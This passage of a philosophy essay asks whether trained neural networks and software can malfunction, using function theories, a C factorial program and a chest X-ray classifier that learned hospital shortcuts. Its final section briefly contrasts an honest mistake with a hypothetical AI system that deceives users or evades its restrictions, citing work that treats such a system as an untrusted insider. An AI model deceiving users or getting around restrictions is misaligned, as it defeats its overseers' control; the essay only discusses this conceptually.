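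The lack of randomness is probably the least serious difference. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, compare training with natural selection in arguing that language models can represent the world. They say that weight configurations that reduce error are more likely to be retained, much as useful traits are in biology, and that a configuration's function depends on its role in minimising the loss. They acknowledge that mutations are random and weight changes are not, but think this makes no difference to function, because both processes create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

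Selection doesn't require random variation, because a selected-effects function depends on why something stayed, not on where it came from. If a kettle manufacturer carefully designs ten new spouts, tries them all and keeps the one that pours best, that spout has still been selected. Gradient descent, however, usually calculates which small change should help and makes that one, without first trying harmful changes and discarding them. The word "retained" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that the change was kept over alternatives, which mostly never existed.

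Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that adaptation does not require a population or reproduction. One of his illustrations is a lock with 23 wheels, each showing a letter, which opens at a certain phrase. Someone trying one random combination per second would need about 10²⁵ years to open it. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, ten minutes is enough, even though there is only one lock and it never reproduces.

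Arthur calls a process cumulative selection when a system's features vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and each new state lasts about as long as the recent ones did. He thinks gradient descent qualifies. The variation comes from the random choice of training examples at each step. The weights change a lot when the loss is high, because the slopes are steep, and hardly change near the best values, so good states last longer. The small step size keeps successive states similar. One objection is that the slope biases the changes. Arthur replies that breeders of plants and animals also control variation, and that their work still counts as selection, though not natural selection.

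This is a good case for calling training a kind of selection, but Arthur is explaining adaptation, and attributing a function requires more than that. If a weight has no effect on the network's output, its gradient is zero, so plain gradient descent doesn't change it. It is as persistent as a weight at its ideal value, but it persists because it does nothing. To attribute a function to a weight, a selected-effects theorist has to show that the weight has its value because of what it does.

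### Retention without reproduction

The most developed attempt to extend functions to things that do not reproduce comes from neuroscience. In the 1960s, researchers covered one eye of newborn kittens. Over the following months, most neurons in the visual cortex came to respond only to the open eye, and they did not recover when the cover came off. Kittens deprived of sight in both eyes kept the normal proportion of neurons that respond to both, so disuse alone could not explain the change. The researchers inferred that connections from the two eyes compete, and that the active ones drive out the others.

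Synapses, the connections between neurons, don't reproduce, but some last and others disappear. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, therefore defines a trait's function as the activity that contributed to its differential reproduction *or its differential retention* within a population. The surviving synapses in the kitten have the function of carrying information from the open eye, because this is why they outlasted their competitors. Garson argues that the reasons for accepting the older theory don't depend on copying, so they apply equally here. A synapse's history distinguishes its function from its accidental effects, explains why the synapse is there, and allows it to have a function that it can no longer perform.

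The words "within a population" exclude cases like rocks on a beach, where hard rocks outlast soft ones but hardness is not their function. Garson argued that these rocks do not form a population, since the survival of one makes no difference to the others. Karen Neander then asked about rocks in a pile, where the hard ones wear down the soft ones. Garson answered that members of a population must interact with many others, not just their neighbours, but this would still count rocks in a tumbler as a population. He has since required members to affect one another's prospects by using a common resource.

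Garson offers this as a theory of biological functions, so applying it to a neural network extends it. Under Hebb's rule, a principle of learning in the brain, a connection grows stronger when one neuron frequently activates another. Garson holds that this process by itself creates no new functions, because it involves no competition. Gradient descent looks rather similar, since it strengthens or weakens each weight according to that weight's own slope, so it may not create new functions by itself either.

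*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the random starting weights of a large network as a population of many varied patterns, in which gradient descent amplifies those that reduce the error and diminishes the rest. To count as a population by Garson's standard, these patterns would also have to compete for something.

Pathways in a neural network arguably do compete, because training adjusts them to reduce the same error. Suppose that the correct output is 1, that two pathways each add something to the answer, and that the loss is the square of the error. If neither pathway contributes yet, the error is 1 and training pushes both of them up. If one already contributes 0.9, the error is only 0.1 and the push on the other is a tenth as strong, so the success of one pathway slows the growth of the other. This competition is milder than the one in the kitten's brain, since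 the weaker pathway just stops growing and may continue to contribute a little. On Garson's theory, gradient descent could therefore give functions to some patterns of weights, but only where such competition occurred, which researchers would have to establish case by case.

### Functions for behaviour

The philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory does not require finding a population. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), Shea names three processes that can stabilise behaviour and so determine what counts as success: natural selection, contribution to the survival of an individual, and learning from feedback. An outcome is successful if past outcomes of that kind helped create or reinforce the system's disposition to behave as it does.

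At least some training is learning from feedback. The description fits reinforcement learning best, because it makes high-scoring answers more likely. A rat that tries various movements and learns to press a lever for food learns in much the same way, and Millikan and Garson both accept such trial-and-error learning as a source of functions. Garson and Papineau also discuss it as a selection process in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*. The possible answers to a question also compete. Their probabilities add up to one, so an answer can become more likely only if others become less likely.

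The selection-history account fits less closely when a network learns from labelled examples. Training pushes a classifier towards the right label even if the classifier has never ranked that label first, so the process is closer to correction than to repeating something that worked. The same is true when a language model learns to predict text. In that case, training reinforces correct predictions of the next piece of text, whether or not the text is true.

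The case for assigning functions based on training is therefore stronger for a model's behaviour than for its individual weights. If a model has learned through rewards to solve arithmetic problems, and damage to its stored weights leaves it unable to solve them, a selected-effects theorist can call this a malfunction without attributing goals to the model.

Millikan's derived functions offer another way to attribute functions to a trained network, one that does not depend on whether training is selection. Engineers have kept and copied training programs because these produce networks that do well on a chosen score. A new network can have the derived function of doing whatever its training program was supposed to make it do, just as a chameleon's new skin pattern can have the function of matching its surroundings. Garson thinks this is an unnecessarily roundabout way to explain new functions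 in the brain, while Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, defends Millikan's additional categories.

The roundabout explanation has an advantage for AI systems because it covers networks trained by any method that engineers have good reason to reuse. But a training program will reduce whatever loss it is given, so the program's own history does not determine whether a particular network is for recognising cats or tumours. That depends on the examples and the score that people chose, much as Thompson's choice of two tones determined what his circuit was for.

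## A faulty program: whether software can malfunction

Unlike Thompson's circuit, whose wiring nobody planned, an ordinary computer program has lines that somebody wrote, and it doesn't wear out. *When Good Software Goes Bad* (2014) describes the usual view that software is in theory a technology that cannot break, so a bug found later must have been a flaw in the original design or its implementation. Floridi and colleagues develop this view into a philosophical argument. They accept that software has functions but conclude that individual copies of it cannot malfunction. They attribute apparent malfunctions to either the hardware or the program's design.

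### Where a program can go wrong

Their example is a short program for calculating factorials. The factorial of a whole number is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to it, so the factorial of 5 is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. By convention, the factorial of 0 is 1. In the programming language C, the program looks like this:

```
long factorial(int n)
{
    if (n == 0)
        return 1;
    else
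        return n * factorial(n - 1);
}
```

Given 3, the program multiplies 3 by the factorial of 2. It finds that factorial by running itself again with 2, and so on down to 0, where it returns 1.

Making such a program takes five steps, and a mistake at each step has different results. *Miscomputation* (Fresco and Primiero, 2013) names the kinds of error, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* summarises them.

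Software development begins with a specification, which states what the program is for (here, computing the factorial of an integer). Suppose a client wants to know how many pairs five people can form, and wrongly asks for a factorial program. The program meets its specification, but it outputs 120 when the client needed 10. In the taxonomy, this kind of misunderstanding is a *mistake*.

The designers then define the inputs and outputs, which here are all integers. If they also allowed fractions, the program would never finish when given 2.5, because repeatedly subtracting 1 gives 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 but never 0. The published program has a milder version of this fault because it accepts negative integers, which have no factorial. Given −1, it counts down, away from 0, until it runs out of memory.

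The algorithm, the method for getting from input to output, comes next. If the designer uses a sum instead of a product, the program calculates 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 and returns 16 instead of 120. This is a *failure*, which means the program does not satisfy its specification.

A programmer then writes the algorithm as code. Leaving out a bracket is a *slip*, meaning that it breaks the rules of the programming language, and the compiler (which translates code into instructions for the machine) will reject the code. Typing one equals sign instead of two causes more trouble because C allows it. A single sign sets n to 0 instead of checking whether it is 0, so the program never stops calling itself.

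Finally, a physical machine runs the program. If the cooling fan breaks and the processor overheats, the result is an *operational malfunction*. Fresco and Primiero argue that "malfunction", as philosophers of artifacts typically use the word, covers only one of the ways computers go wrong.

### Dysfunction and misfunction

Floridi and colleagues define malfunction by comparing an individual copy, or token, with its kind, or type. A token dysfunctions if it performs its function less reliably or less effectively than people can justifiably expect of tokens of its type. A car's starter motor with a few missing teeth is unreliable because it fails whenever the gap lines up with the flywheel. A cracked windscreen wiper that leaves streaks is ineffective. But a cheap dart gun that often misses is not dysfunctional if other guns of the same model miss just as often.

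A token misfunctions if using it has a side effect that normal tokens of its type do not have and that gives people a reason not to use it. For example, one model of film camera took good pictures, but some units overheated and could burn the photographer. A whole type misfunctions if its tokens typically have a bad side effect that a comparable type could avoid. One model of gas oven cooked well but scorched the kitchen floor because the manufacturer had not fitted an adequate heat shield. Petrol cars do not misfunction by polluting as long as no comparable car avoids it, though Floridi and colleagues expect that judgement to change as cleaner cars become widely available.

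One could object that misfunction only seems distinct from dysfunction because the function has been incompletely described. If a camera's function is to take pictures *without burning anyone*, the overheating camera fails to perform it. Floridi and colleagues reply that the list of exclusions would never end, because a camera also shouldn't smell, smoke or interfere with the radio. They treat such requirements as constraints on how a thing performs its function.

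Their definition of dysfunction excludes design errors. If every pen of a certain model fails to write, the model is badly designed, but no single pen dysfunctions, because each works as well as the others. But on Baker's definition, a design error can cause a malfunction in every copy.

### The argument that copies cannot malfunction

Floridi and colleagues argue that a software token can neither dysfunction nor misfunction, and that a software type can misfunction only by comparison with another possible type.

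The argument against dysfunction is that all copies of a program contain the same instructions. If the factorial program has a plus sign in the wrong place, every copy returns 16, and none is less reliable than the rest. Copies can differ if a scratch on a disc corrupts an instruction, but then the hardware is at fault. A faulty compiler could also introduce errors into a correct program. Floridi and colleagues answer that a compiler is software too, so the same argument applies to it, and the fault lies in the compiler's design.

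They also argue that if a programmer meant to multiply *x* and *y* but wrote code that adds them, one should, strictly speaking, judge each copy as a program for adding, and by that standard it works.

This second reason proves too much, because anything works correctly when judged by its own structure. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, accepts a conclusion of this kind even for hardware. An AND gate is a component that should put out a high voltage only if both of its inputs are high. Suppose its sensitivity changes so that one high input is enough. Dewhurst agrees that the gate is malfunctioning, but holds that it is not computing wrongly, since it still follows the rule its new physical structure embodies. That may be a sensible way to describe computation, but a customer who bought a program for multiplying wants to know whether it does what it is supposed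 to do, and the code alone is not enough to settle that.

The fact that all copies are alike is a better reason, but it matters only if one compares a program solely with its own copies. Floridi and colleagues say that if every camera of one model failed to take pictures, one could call the model dysfunctional in comparison with cameras in general. Likewise, the program that answers 16 is dysfunctional in comparison with factorial programs in general. Their definition also depends on what people can *justifiably expect*, an idea they leave for later analysis. Someone who buys a program labelled "factorial" can surely expect 120. An intention theory of software supports this expectation. *An intentionalist understanding of software functions*, a 2026 paper by Jeroen de Haas listed on PhilPeople, defends the idea that software functions reflect the effects designers intend.

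The thesis that tokens cannot misfunction also depends on having no normal copy to compare with a faulty one. Floridi and colleagues give the example of an upgrade to the online game *EVE Online* that deleted boot.ini, a Windows start-up file. They say several thousand computers would not start, and they attribute the problem to the upgrade's design because every copy had the same fault.

For types, Floridi and colleagues imagine a version of Microsoft Word that restarts whenever a user types some English, switches to a right-to-left language, and indents the text. If OpenOffice Writer does the same job without restarting, that version of Word misfunctions by comparison. They say this would hold even if Word were the only word processor in the world, because a better program need only be possible, as another way of meeting the same general requirements. They still doubt that this is a genuine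 misfunction, because the fault always comes from an error in the design or specification.

### Control and self-containedness

De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reply that this argument rests on two assumptions. The first, which they call complete control, is that software engineers completely determine how a machine behaves. The second, self-containedness, is that they do so through a single unit, the software. De Haas and Houkes reject both and conclude that digital products can perform differently, and often badly, without any hardware failure or design error.

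They argue against complete control on the grounds that software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably. Testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs. A program that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and at a billion tests per second, checking them all would take about 10²² years. Mathematical proof can cover every input at once, but proofs for large programs are hard to produce, and a proof about the code does not guarantee that the hardware will work.

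This is good evidence that programmers lack complete control, but it doesn't refute the claim that the faults are design errors. A misplaced plus sign is in the design whether or not anyone could have found it. The lack of control matters more for whether anyone is to blame.

De Haas and Houkes point to a deeper objection to self-containedness: many people and processes now play a part in creating and running software. The *EVE Online* upgrade, which they also discuss, is a good example. Thorsteinsson (2007) gave the game company's account in *About the boot.ini issue*. The installer was supposed to delete the game's own boot.ini file, but its script gave only the file's name, not its full location. The developers assumed that the installer would look in the game's folder, as it did for other commands. Instead it deleted the Windows file of the same name from the top level of the drive. Windows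 could still restart if it was on the first partition of the drive, so many computers recovered without help. Most of the company's own computers had this layout, so it didn't find the problem in testing. Fewer than 215 affected users contacted the company.

Identical copies of the upgrade therefore had different results on computers with no broken parts. The upgrade alone did not determine whether a computer would start. But the script contained a design error, so the case doesn't show that software can fail without one.

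The factorial program can also behave differently without a hardware failure. C gives compiler makers some choice over how many bits to use for a type of integer called `long`. Compilers for 64-bit Linux usually use 64 bits, and compilers for 64-bit Windows usually use 32. The factorial of 13 is 6,227,020,800, which doesn't fit into 32 bits, so the same code typically gives the right answer under Linux and 1,932,053,504 under Windows, even on the same laptop. Floridi and colleagues count versions of one program for different machines as copies of the same software. By their own definition, the Windows copy seems to dysfunction, because it is less reliable than the Linux copy. They could answer that the programmer should have chosen a larger integer type. That may well be true, but it shows only that a dysfunction can result from a design error.

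Programmers also rely on simplified descriptions of hardware. A workshop report by the National Academies discusses Spectre, a security flaw that showed how misleading those descriptions can be. To save time, many processors predict which instructions are coming and run them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results but leaves traces in its fast memory, from which another program may be able to work out secret data. A program can therefore leak a secret even though its code follows every rule its programmer knew and no part of the processor has broken. One can call this a design error in the processor, but then the error is not in the program that leaked the secret.

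What a program is supposed to do may also change after its release. In 2000, Tatsuo Horiuchi took up digital painting, using the drawing tools in the spreadsheet program Excel. According to Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, Excel's developers later promoted the technique and improved the tools. Under a strict reading of the original specification, such pictures would be an unintended side effect. Buda and colleagues think an unforeseen use is an error only if the specification explicitly forbids it. Their approach draws on the ICE theory, and Horiuchi, like the Panamanian owner of the old vending machine, found a new plan for an existing artifact.

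### Who is to blame

If software cannot malfunction, every failure not caused by hardware is somebody's design error. Floridi and colleagues say that only the designer can be responsible for such errors. De Haas and Houkes observe that this gives software engineers more extensive responsibilities than the makers of other artifacts have. For example, a kettle manufacturer can sometimes attribute a fault to ordinary wear, an explanation that is never available to a software company on this view.

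However, to blame the designer for an error in a design, one has to show not only that the fault lies in the design but also that the designer could reasonably have foreseen or prevented it. De Haas (2025), in a summary of the paper under the same title, writes that there is often no single clear answer to what failed, why it failed, or who could have anticipated the failure.

Several people could have prevented the *EVE Online* failure. The game's developers could have used a different file name, the writers of the installer's documentation could have stated more firmly that the command needed a full location, and Microsoft could have protected its start-up files. Buda and colleagues report that de Haas and Houkes assign some of the blame to the Windows engineers, and object that this merely moves the burden from one group of software engineers to another. The objection is fair if the aim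 was to relieve engineers as a profession, but which group made the error matters a great deal to an individual engineer. Thorsteinsson, speaking for the game company, declined to blame Microsoft and said the company's own developers should have been more careful.

The law has not generally held software makers to such a demanding standard. Musser (2025), in the *New York University Law Review*, describes them as now nearly immune in tort, the area of law under which people can claim compensation for harm.

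### The step that training leaves out

Suppose developers trained a neural network to calculate factorials, using pairs of numbers such as 3 and 6, or 4 and 24. They would still have a specification and have decided that the network takes in numbers and outputs numbers. Somebody would have written the training code, and a physical machine would run the trained network. But nobody would have designed an algorithm for getting from 4 to 24, so if the network returned 16 when given 5, an engineer could not look for a plus sign that should have been a multiplication sign.

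Buda and colleagues think that a trained model also lacks a functional specification, an even earlier step in the process, because what the model does emerges from its training examples. This seems too strong for a model trained to compute factorials, since mathematics determines the right answer for every input before training begins. The claim is more plausible for a classifier of cats and dogs. Its developers know what they want it for but can't write down which arrangements of pixels make a cat, so they use labelled photographs.

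Buda and colleagues therefore recommend judging the training examples, the training program and the finished model together as one system. Faults in the examples or the training program then count as errors in the system's design. If somebody has labelled a photograph of a cat "dog", for instance, an investigator can identify and correct the error. But the classifier may still mistake some cats for dogs even if every label is right and the training program works as intended. Every copy of the classifier will then make the same mistake, as every copy of a badly written program would, though nobody may have made an error in the labels or the code.

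## An X-ray classifier that learned to recognise the hospital: failure without wants

A classifier can use the wrong evidence even when its labels are correct and its code works. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks did best on tests where recognising the hospital helped to predict the disease. Such a network is non-agentic, so wanting the wrong thing cannot explain its failure.

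### The 2018 study

Zech and colleagues used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. The share labelled with pneumonia was 34.2 per cent at Mount Sinai, 1.2 per cent at NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana, partly because the patients differed. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana X-rays came from outpatients. The labels also differed, because the program that labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays counted one as positive even if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

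The researchers trained one network on NIH X-rays, one on Mount Sinai X-rays and one on both, then tested them on X-rays not used in training. They measured performance by the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training hospital | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
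|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on the pooled pictures, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on each hospital separately. The pooled score is higher because the AUC compares every patient who has pneumonia with every patient who doesn't, including those from the other hospital. With these rates of pneumonia, about 73 per cent of the pairs in the pooled test match a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who doesn't. Knowing only the hospital is enough to rank all of those pairs correctly, but it is no better than chance for two patients from the same hospital. Together this gives an AUC of about 0.86 without any information about the lungs, and when Zech and colleagues ranked the pictures by hospital alone, they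 got 0.861.

A separate network, trained to identify the hospital from the X-ray, was right for 99.95 per cent of the NIH images and 99.98 per cent of the Mount Sinai ones. One strong clue was a metal token that staff place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital, perhaps because of differences in scanning or image processing, so covering the token would not have removed the information.

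This proves that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia networks used it. To test whether they did, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5 per cent of each set. In one set, both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, and the network trained on it scored 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. In another, the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH. The network trained on that set scored 0.899 on new patients from the same mixture, but 0.641 in Indiana.

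The rise is good evidence that the networks used which hospital a picture came from, because the researchers had varied only how the disease was divided between the two hospitals. The harm in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 Indiana pictures had a pneumonia label. The margins of error are therefore wide, and those for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. In the main experiment, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest score in Indiana, though the margins overlap there too. The clearest damage was to the test itself, since a hospital that bought the network because of its score of 0.931 would have got a score closer to 0.8.

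Training and testing within one hospital might not avoid the problem. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its inpatients without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1 per cent against 32.8). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with their colours inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images.

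### A model with two cues

Researchers call a cue like the hospital a shortcut: it predicts the answer in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. A model small enough to train by hand can end up relying on one even though nobody makes a mistake in training it. Suppose it gives each picture the score

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ is the strength of a sign of disease and x₂ is the strength of an incidental mark, such as the metal token. In every positive training picture, x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3, and the correct score is 1. In every negative picture, both cues are absent and the correct score is 0. The model gives these pictures 0 whatever its weights are, so they never change the weights.

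Both weights start at zero. If the error is the correct score minus the model's score, and the loss is half the square of the error, then each step of gradient descent adds this amount to each weight:

step size × error × strength of the cue

With a step size of 0.05, the first step changes the weights to w₁ = 0.05 and w₂ = 0.15, which gives a positive picture a score of 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5. The second changes them to 0.075 and 0.225, for a score of 0.75. The error halves with each step, and w₂ is always three times w₁. The weights approach w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3, where the score is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 and the loss is zero.

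The model is now perfect by the standard of its training. But it gives a score of 0.1 to a picture with only the sign of disease and 0.9 to one with only the mark. If a clinic flags every score above 0.5, it will miss every diseased patient whose picture lacks the mark and flag every healthy patient whose picture has it. Changing the threshold can't fix both errors, because any threshold low enough to flag the sign alone will also flag the mark alone.

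The weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 would have fitted the training pictures equally well and given the clinic the model it wanted. Gradient descent arrives at the other solution because the mark is three times as strong as the sign, so the mark gets three times the weight and contributes nine times as much to the score. If the mark's strength were 1/3, the same procedure would end with the sign contributing 0.9 and the mark 0.1, and the clinic might never notice a problem.

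Adding healthy patients with the mark to the training pictures would fix the model. It can give them the correct score of 0 only if w₂ = 0, and it then needs w₁ = 1 to score the positive pictures correctly. Zech and colleagues' pooled data contained such counterexamples, since most Mount Sinai patients did not have pneumonia. But knowing the hospital still helped predict pneumonia enough that a network could lower its loss by using it along with the lungs.

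### Shortcuts in later systems

Treatments can also be shortcuts. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) report in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* that an earlier team found that a network of the kind Zech and colleagues used had an AUC of 0.940 for pictures with drains and 0.770 for those without. When Pedersen and colleagues tested a newer model, MedCLIP, the gap was smaller, with AUCs of 0.840 and 0.812. That comparison is shaky, because three of the five "no drain" pictures they inspected contained a drain.

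Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, created almost exactly the two-cue situation with real X-rays. They trained a classifier on 576 patients who had both a collapsed lung and a drain, and 576 who had neither. Its last stage was a weighted sum, as in the example above, but with 768 inputs. They then tested it on all four combinations of collapsed lung and drain, and in the combination where it did worst, it was right 33.3 per cent of the time, compared with 56.0 per cent for a classifier trained on a balanced set. The second figure is also low, so the shortcut was not the classifier's only weakness.

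Larger models and more data have not removed the problem. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 comparison of network designs, found that every design did well on data from the source it was trained on and consistently poorly on data from elsewhere. The size of the drop depended more on the pair of datasets than on the design. In pathology, where models examine slides of tissue, the unwanted cue is the medical centre that prepared the slide. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested large general-purpose models that others adapt for particular tasks, and found that all of them strongly encoded the centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the centre could be predicted with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy for nine of the ten models, and that classification errors tended to follow the centre.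 *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) still found no model that was robust on every kind of sample.

A model can also use a cue that is not in the picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer questions about chest X-rays from the wording of the questions alone. It ranked first on a standard benchmark, ahead of much larger models that were given the pictures, and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. The benchmark therefore did not measure the ability to read an X-ray.

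Shortcuts can be hard to detect from a model's results. *Mask of Truth*, a study that hid parts of medical images from networks, found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays, but the same performance analysis gave no sign of them in eye photographs, where they can be better hidden. A common safeguard is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested such maps on two classifiers trained on NIH chest X-rays. Adding the maps to an error detector based on the classifier's confidence never raised the detector's AUC by more than 0.011. At two hospitals in Hanoi, the maps made the detector for one classifier worse, because the relation between a plausible map and a correct answer had reversed.

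### The case for "malfunction"

Suppose a company sells a network like Zech and colleagues' for use in any American hospital, and it often misses pneumonia at a hospital in Indiana. On Baker's definition, the classifier malfunctions there, because detecting signs of pneumonia in X-rays is physically possible, the staff are using the product as the company told them to, and Indiana is among the conditions it was meant for. If the company had offered it only to NIH and Mount Sinai, Indiana would be outside those conditions, and whoever took it there would be to blame.

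This verdict doesn't depend on whether the network was trying to find pneumonia, identify hospitals, or do anything at all. The standard comes from the clinical purpose, which an outsider couldn't infer from the weights or the test scores. Zech and colleagues point out that a classifier that detects chest drains might do well at many hospitals, because doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains. It would still be nearly useless in an emergency department, where the point is to find patients nobody has treated yet. Conversely, a health service that wants to predict how many pneumonia patients each hospital will have could reasonably use the hospital as a cue.

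The word "malfunction" also makes it easier to see who is responsible. Melo, in a conceptual paper on the language of AI alignment, argues that ascribing values, intentions or goals to technical systems can obscure the responsibility of the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them. That argument supports functional language in general, and "malfunction" is an obvious candidate because it describes the classifier as a faulty product that people made and approved. The protection is limited, though, because companies also say "the software malfunctioned" to present a bad decision as bad luck.

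Not every wrong answer should count as a malfunction. In Chapagai and colleagues' tests, between 47 and 66 per cent of the findings the classifiers flagged were false alarms, even though they ranked images fairly well. A screening tool may produce many false alarms by design, because missing a disease is worse. It makes more sense to apply "malfunction" to a pattern of failure than to one misread X-ray, for the same reason that a vending machine's owner ignores one rejected quarter in a thousand.

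Theories based on selection history give this verdict less support than intention theories do. In the two-cue example, every correction that built up the weights came from a picture with both cues. The training history therefore doesn't favour detecting the disease over detecting the mark, and if anything it favours the mark, which accounted for nine-tenths of the reduction in loss. A selected-effects theorist could say that a model which flags a healthy, marked patient is doing just what training reinforced. To recover the clinical standard, the theorist would have to look at a later stage of selection, such as hospitals keeping the product because it finds disease, but a new product has no such history yet.

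### The case for "design error"

Every copy of the classifier has the same weights, so Floridi and colleagues' argument about ordinary software seems to apply, and the fault lies in the design. One can still compare the classifier with others of its general kind, but if they all rely on shortcuts, a customer may have no right to expect better.

That defence is getting weaker, because researchers have built classifiers that avoid particular shortcuts. *RoentMod* found that chest X-ray models used signs of other diseases as shortcuts, and that adding artificially edited X-rays to the training data stopped this. Fel and colleagues instead used a penalty that raises the loss when the classifier's answer depends on an unwanted cue. In the two-cue example, even a small penalty on the mark's contribution leaves w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 as the only weights with zero loss. With the drains, the penalty raised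 the classifier's worst result to about the level of balanced training, and in some versions above it.

A second argument for "design error" is that training succeeded by its own measure. The loss went down and the network did well on new patients from the same hospitals, so no step of the process failed. This is true, but it is a poor argument against "malfunction", because kettles made perfectly to a faulty drawing will still leak. The success of training does establish that an investigator should look for the fault in what the developers set out to do, not in how the computer carried it out.

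Repair is a better test. A technician can fix a broken kettle by making it like the working ones, but there is no working copy of the classifier to imitate. Retraining produces new weights, and therefore a new model, which the company would send to every customer. Some failures can be fixed in a single copy, however. At Stanford, one of Chapagai and colleagues' classifiers caught only 0.8 per cent of patients with edema (fluid in the lungs), down from 42.4 per cent at NIH. It still ranked the pictures well, with an AUC above 0.82. The threshold chosen at NIH was wrong for Stanford, and a hospital could set a new one on its own copy, much as a shopkeeper adjusts a scale. Changing the threshold would not fix the two-cue model, which gives the mark more weight than the disease.

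If the fault is a design error, it lies in the choice of data, even though no specification required the classifier to use the hospital as a cue. Somebody had to decide to pool data from a hospital where a third of the pictures have a pneumonia label with data from one where hardly any do, and to test the result on the same mixture. In Zech and colleagues' experiment, equalising the pneumonia rates nearly eliminated the performance gap between the familiar hospitals and Indiana. Buda and colleagues would therefore count the choice of data as part of the design, since a different choice would have produced a different classifier. The developers weren't necessarily careless, because competent people can easily overlook a cue that a network picks up at once, as the inverted colours at Mount Sinai show.

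The two descriptions are compatible on Baker's view, as they were for the Ford Pinto. "Malfunction" is more useful to the hospital, which has a reason to stop using the product whatever the cause. The company is better served by "design error", because it implies that sending the hospital a fresh copy would not help. Researchers in the field mostly use neither term. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists their usual terms as shortcuts, spurious correlations, confounders and Clever Hans behaviour, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

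### What "misalignment" would add

In the broad sense, the classifier is misaligned by definition, since its makers did not intend it to identify hospitals. *Misalignment Risks*, part of an AI safety textbook, defines alignment in similarly broad terms, and some medical researchers have adopted the word. In *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025) test whether a chest X-ray classifier's answer changes when they alter an image to suggest a different race or sex but keep the medical content the same. They do not argue for using the word "alignment", and their work could equally be titled "bias in medical imaging".

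Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, instead call it misalignment when an AI system *knowingly* causes harm against its developer's intent, and a mistake when the system doesn't know that its outputs will cause harm. The X-ray classifier's failure looks clearly like a mistake, but they explain in a footnote that they use "knowingly" very expansively and include cases where a model has learned an "instinctive" bias. The classifier's learned association between Mount Sinai and pneumonia might qualify. If it does, their distinction would no longer separate the classifier from a system that deceives its users.

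Shah and colleagues' reason for the distinction is more helpful than their definition. They group risks by what people can do about them. For mistakes, they recommend ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and introducing a system in stages. For misalignment, they add precautions suited to an adversary, such as restricting the system's access and treating it as an untrusted insider. A hospital with a bad X-ray classifier needs only the first kind of remedy, because the classifier will not try to get around its restrictions.

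An engineer who hears that the classifier relies on the wrong cue can check how often the cue and the disease occur together, collect X-rays in which only one of them is present, and retrain. If they hear only that the classifier is misaligned in the broad sense, they learn that it doesn't do what people wanted, which they presumably already knew from the complaint. Calling it misaligned in the narrow sense would tell them more, but it would be false. A system that was trying to identify hospitals might search for other evidence if someone covered the mark. In the two-cue model, the only effect of covering the mark is that the score for a diseased patient drops from 1 to 0.1.

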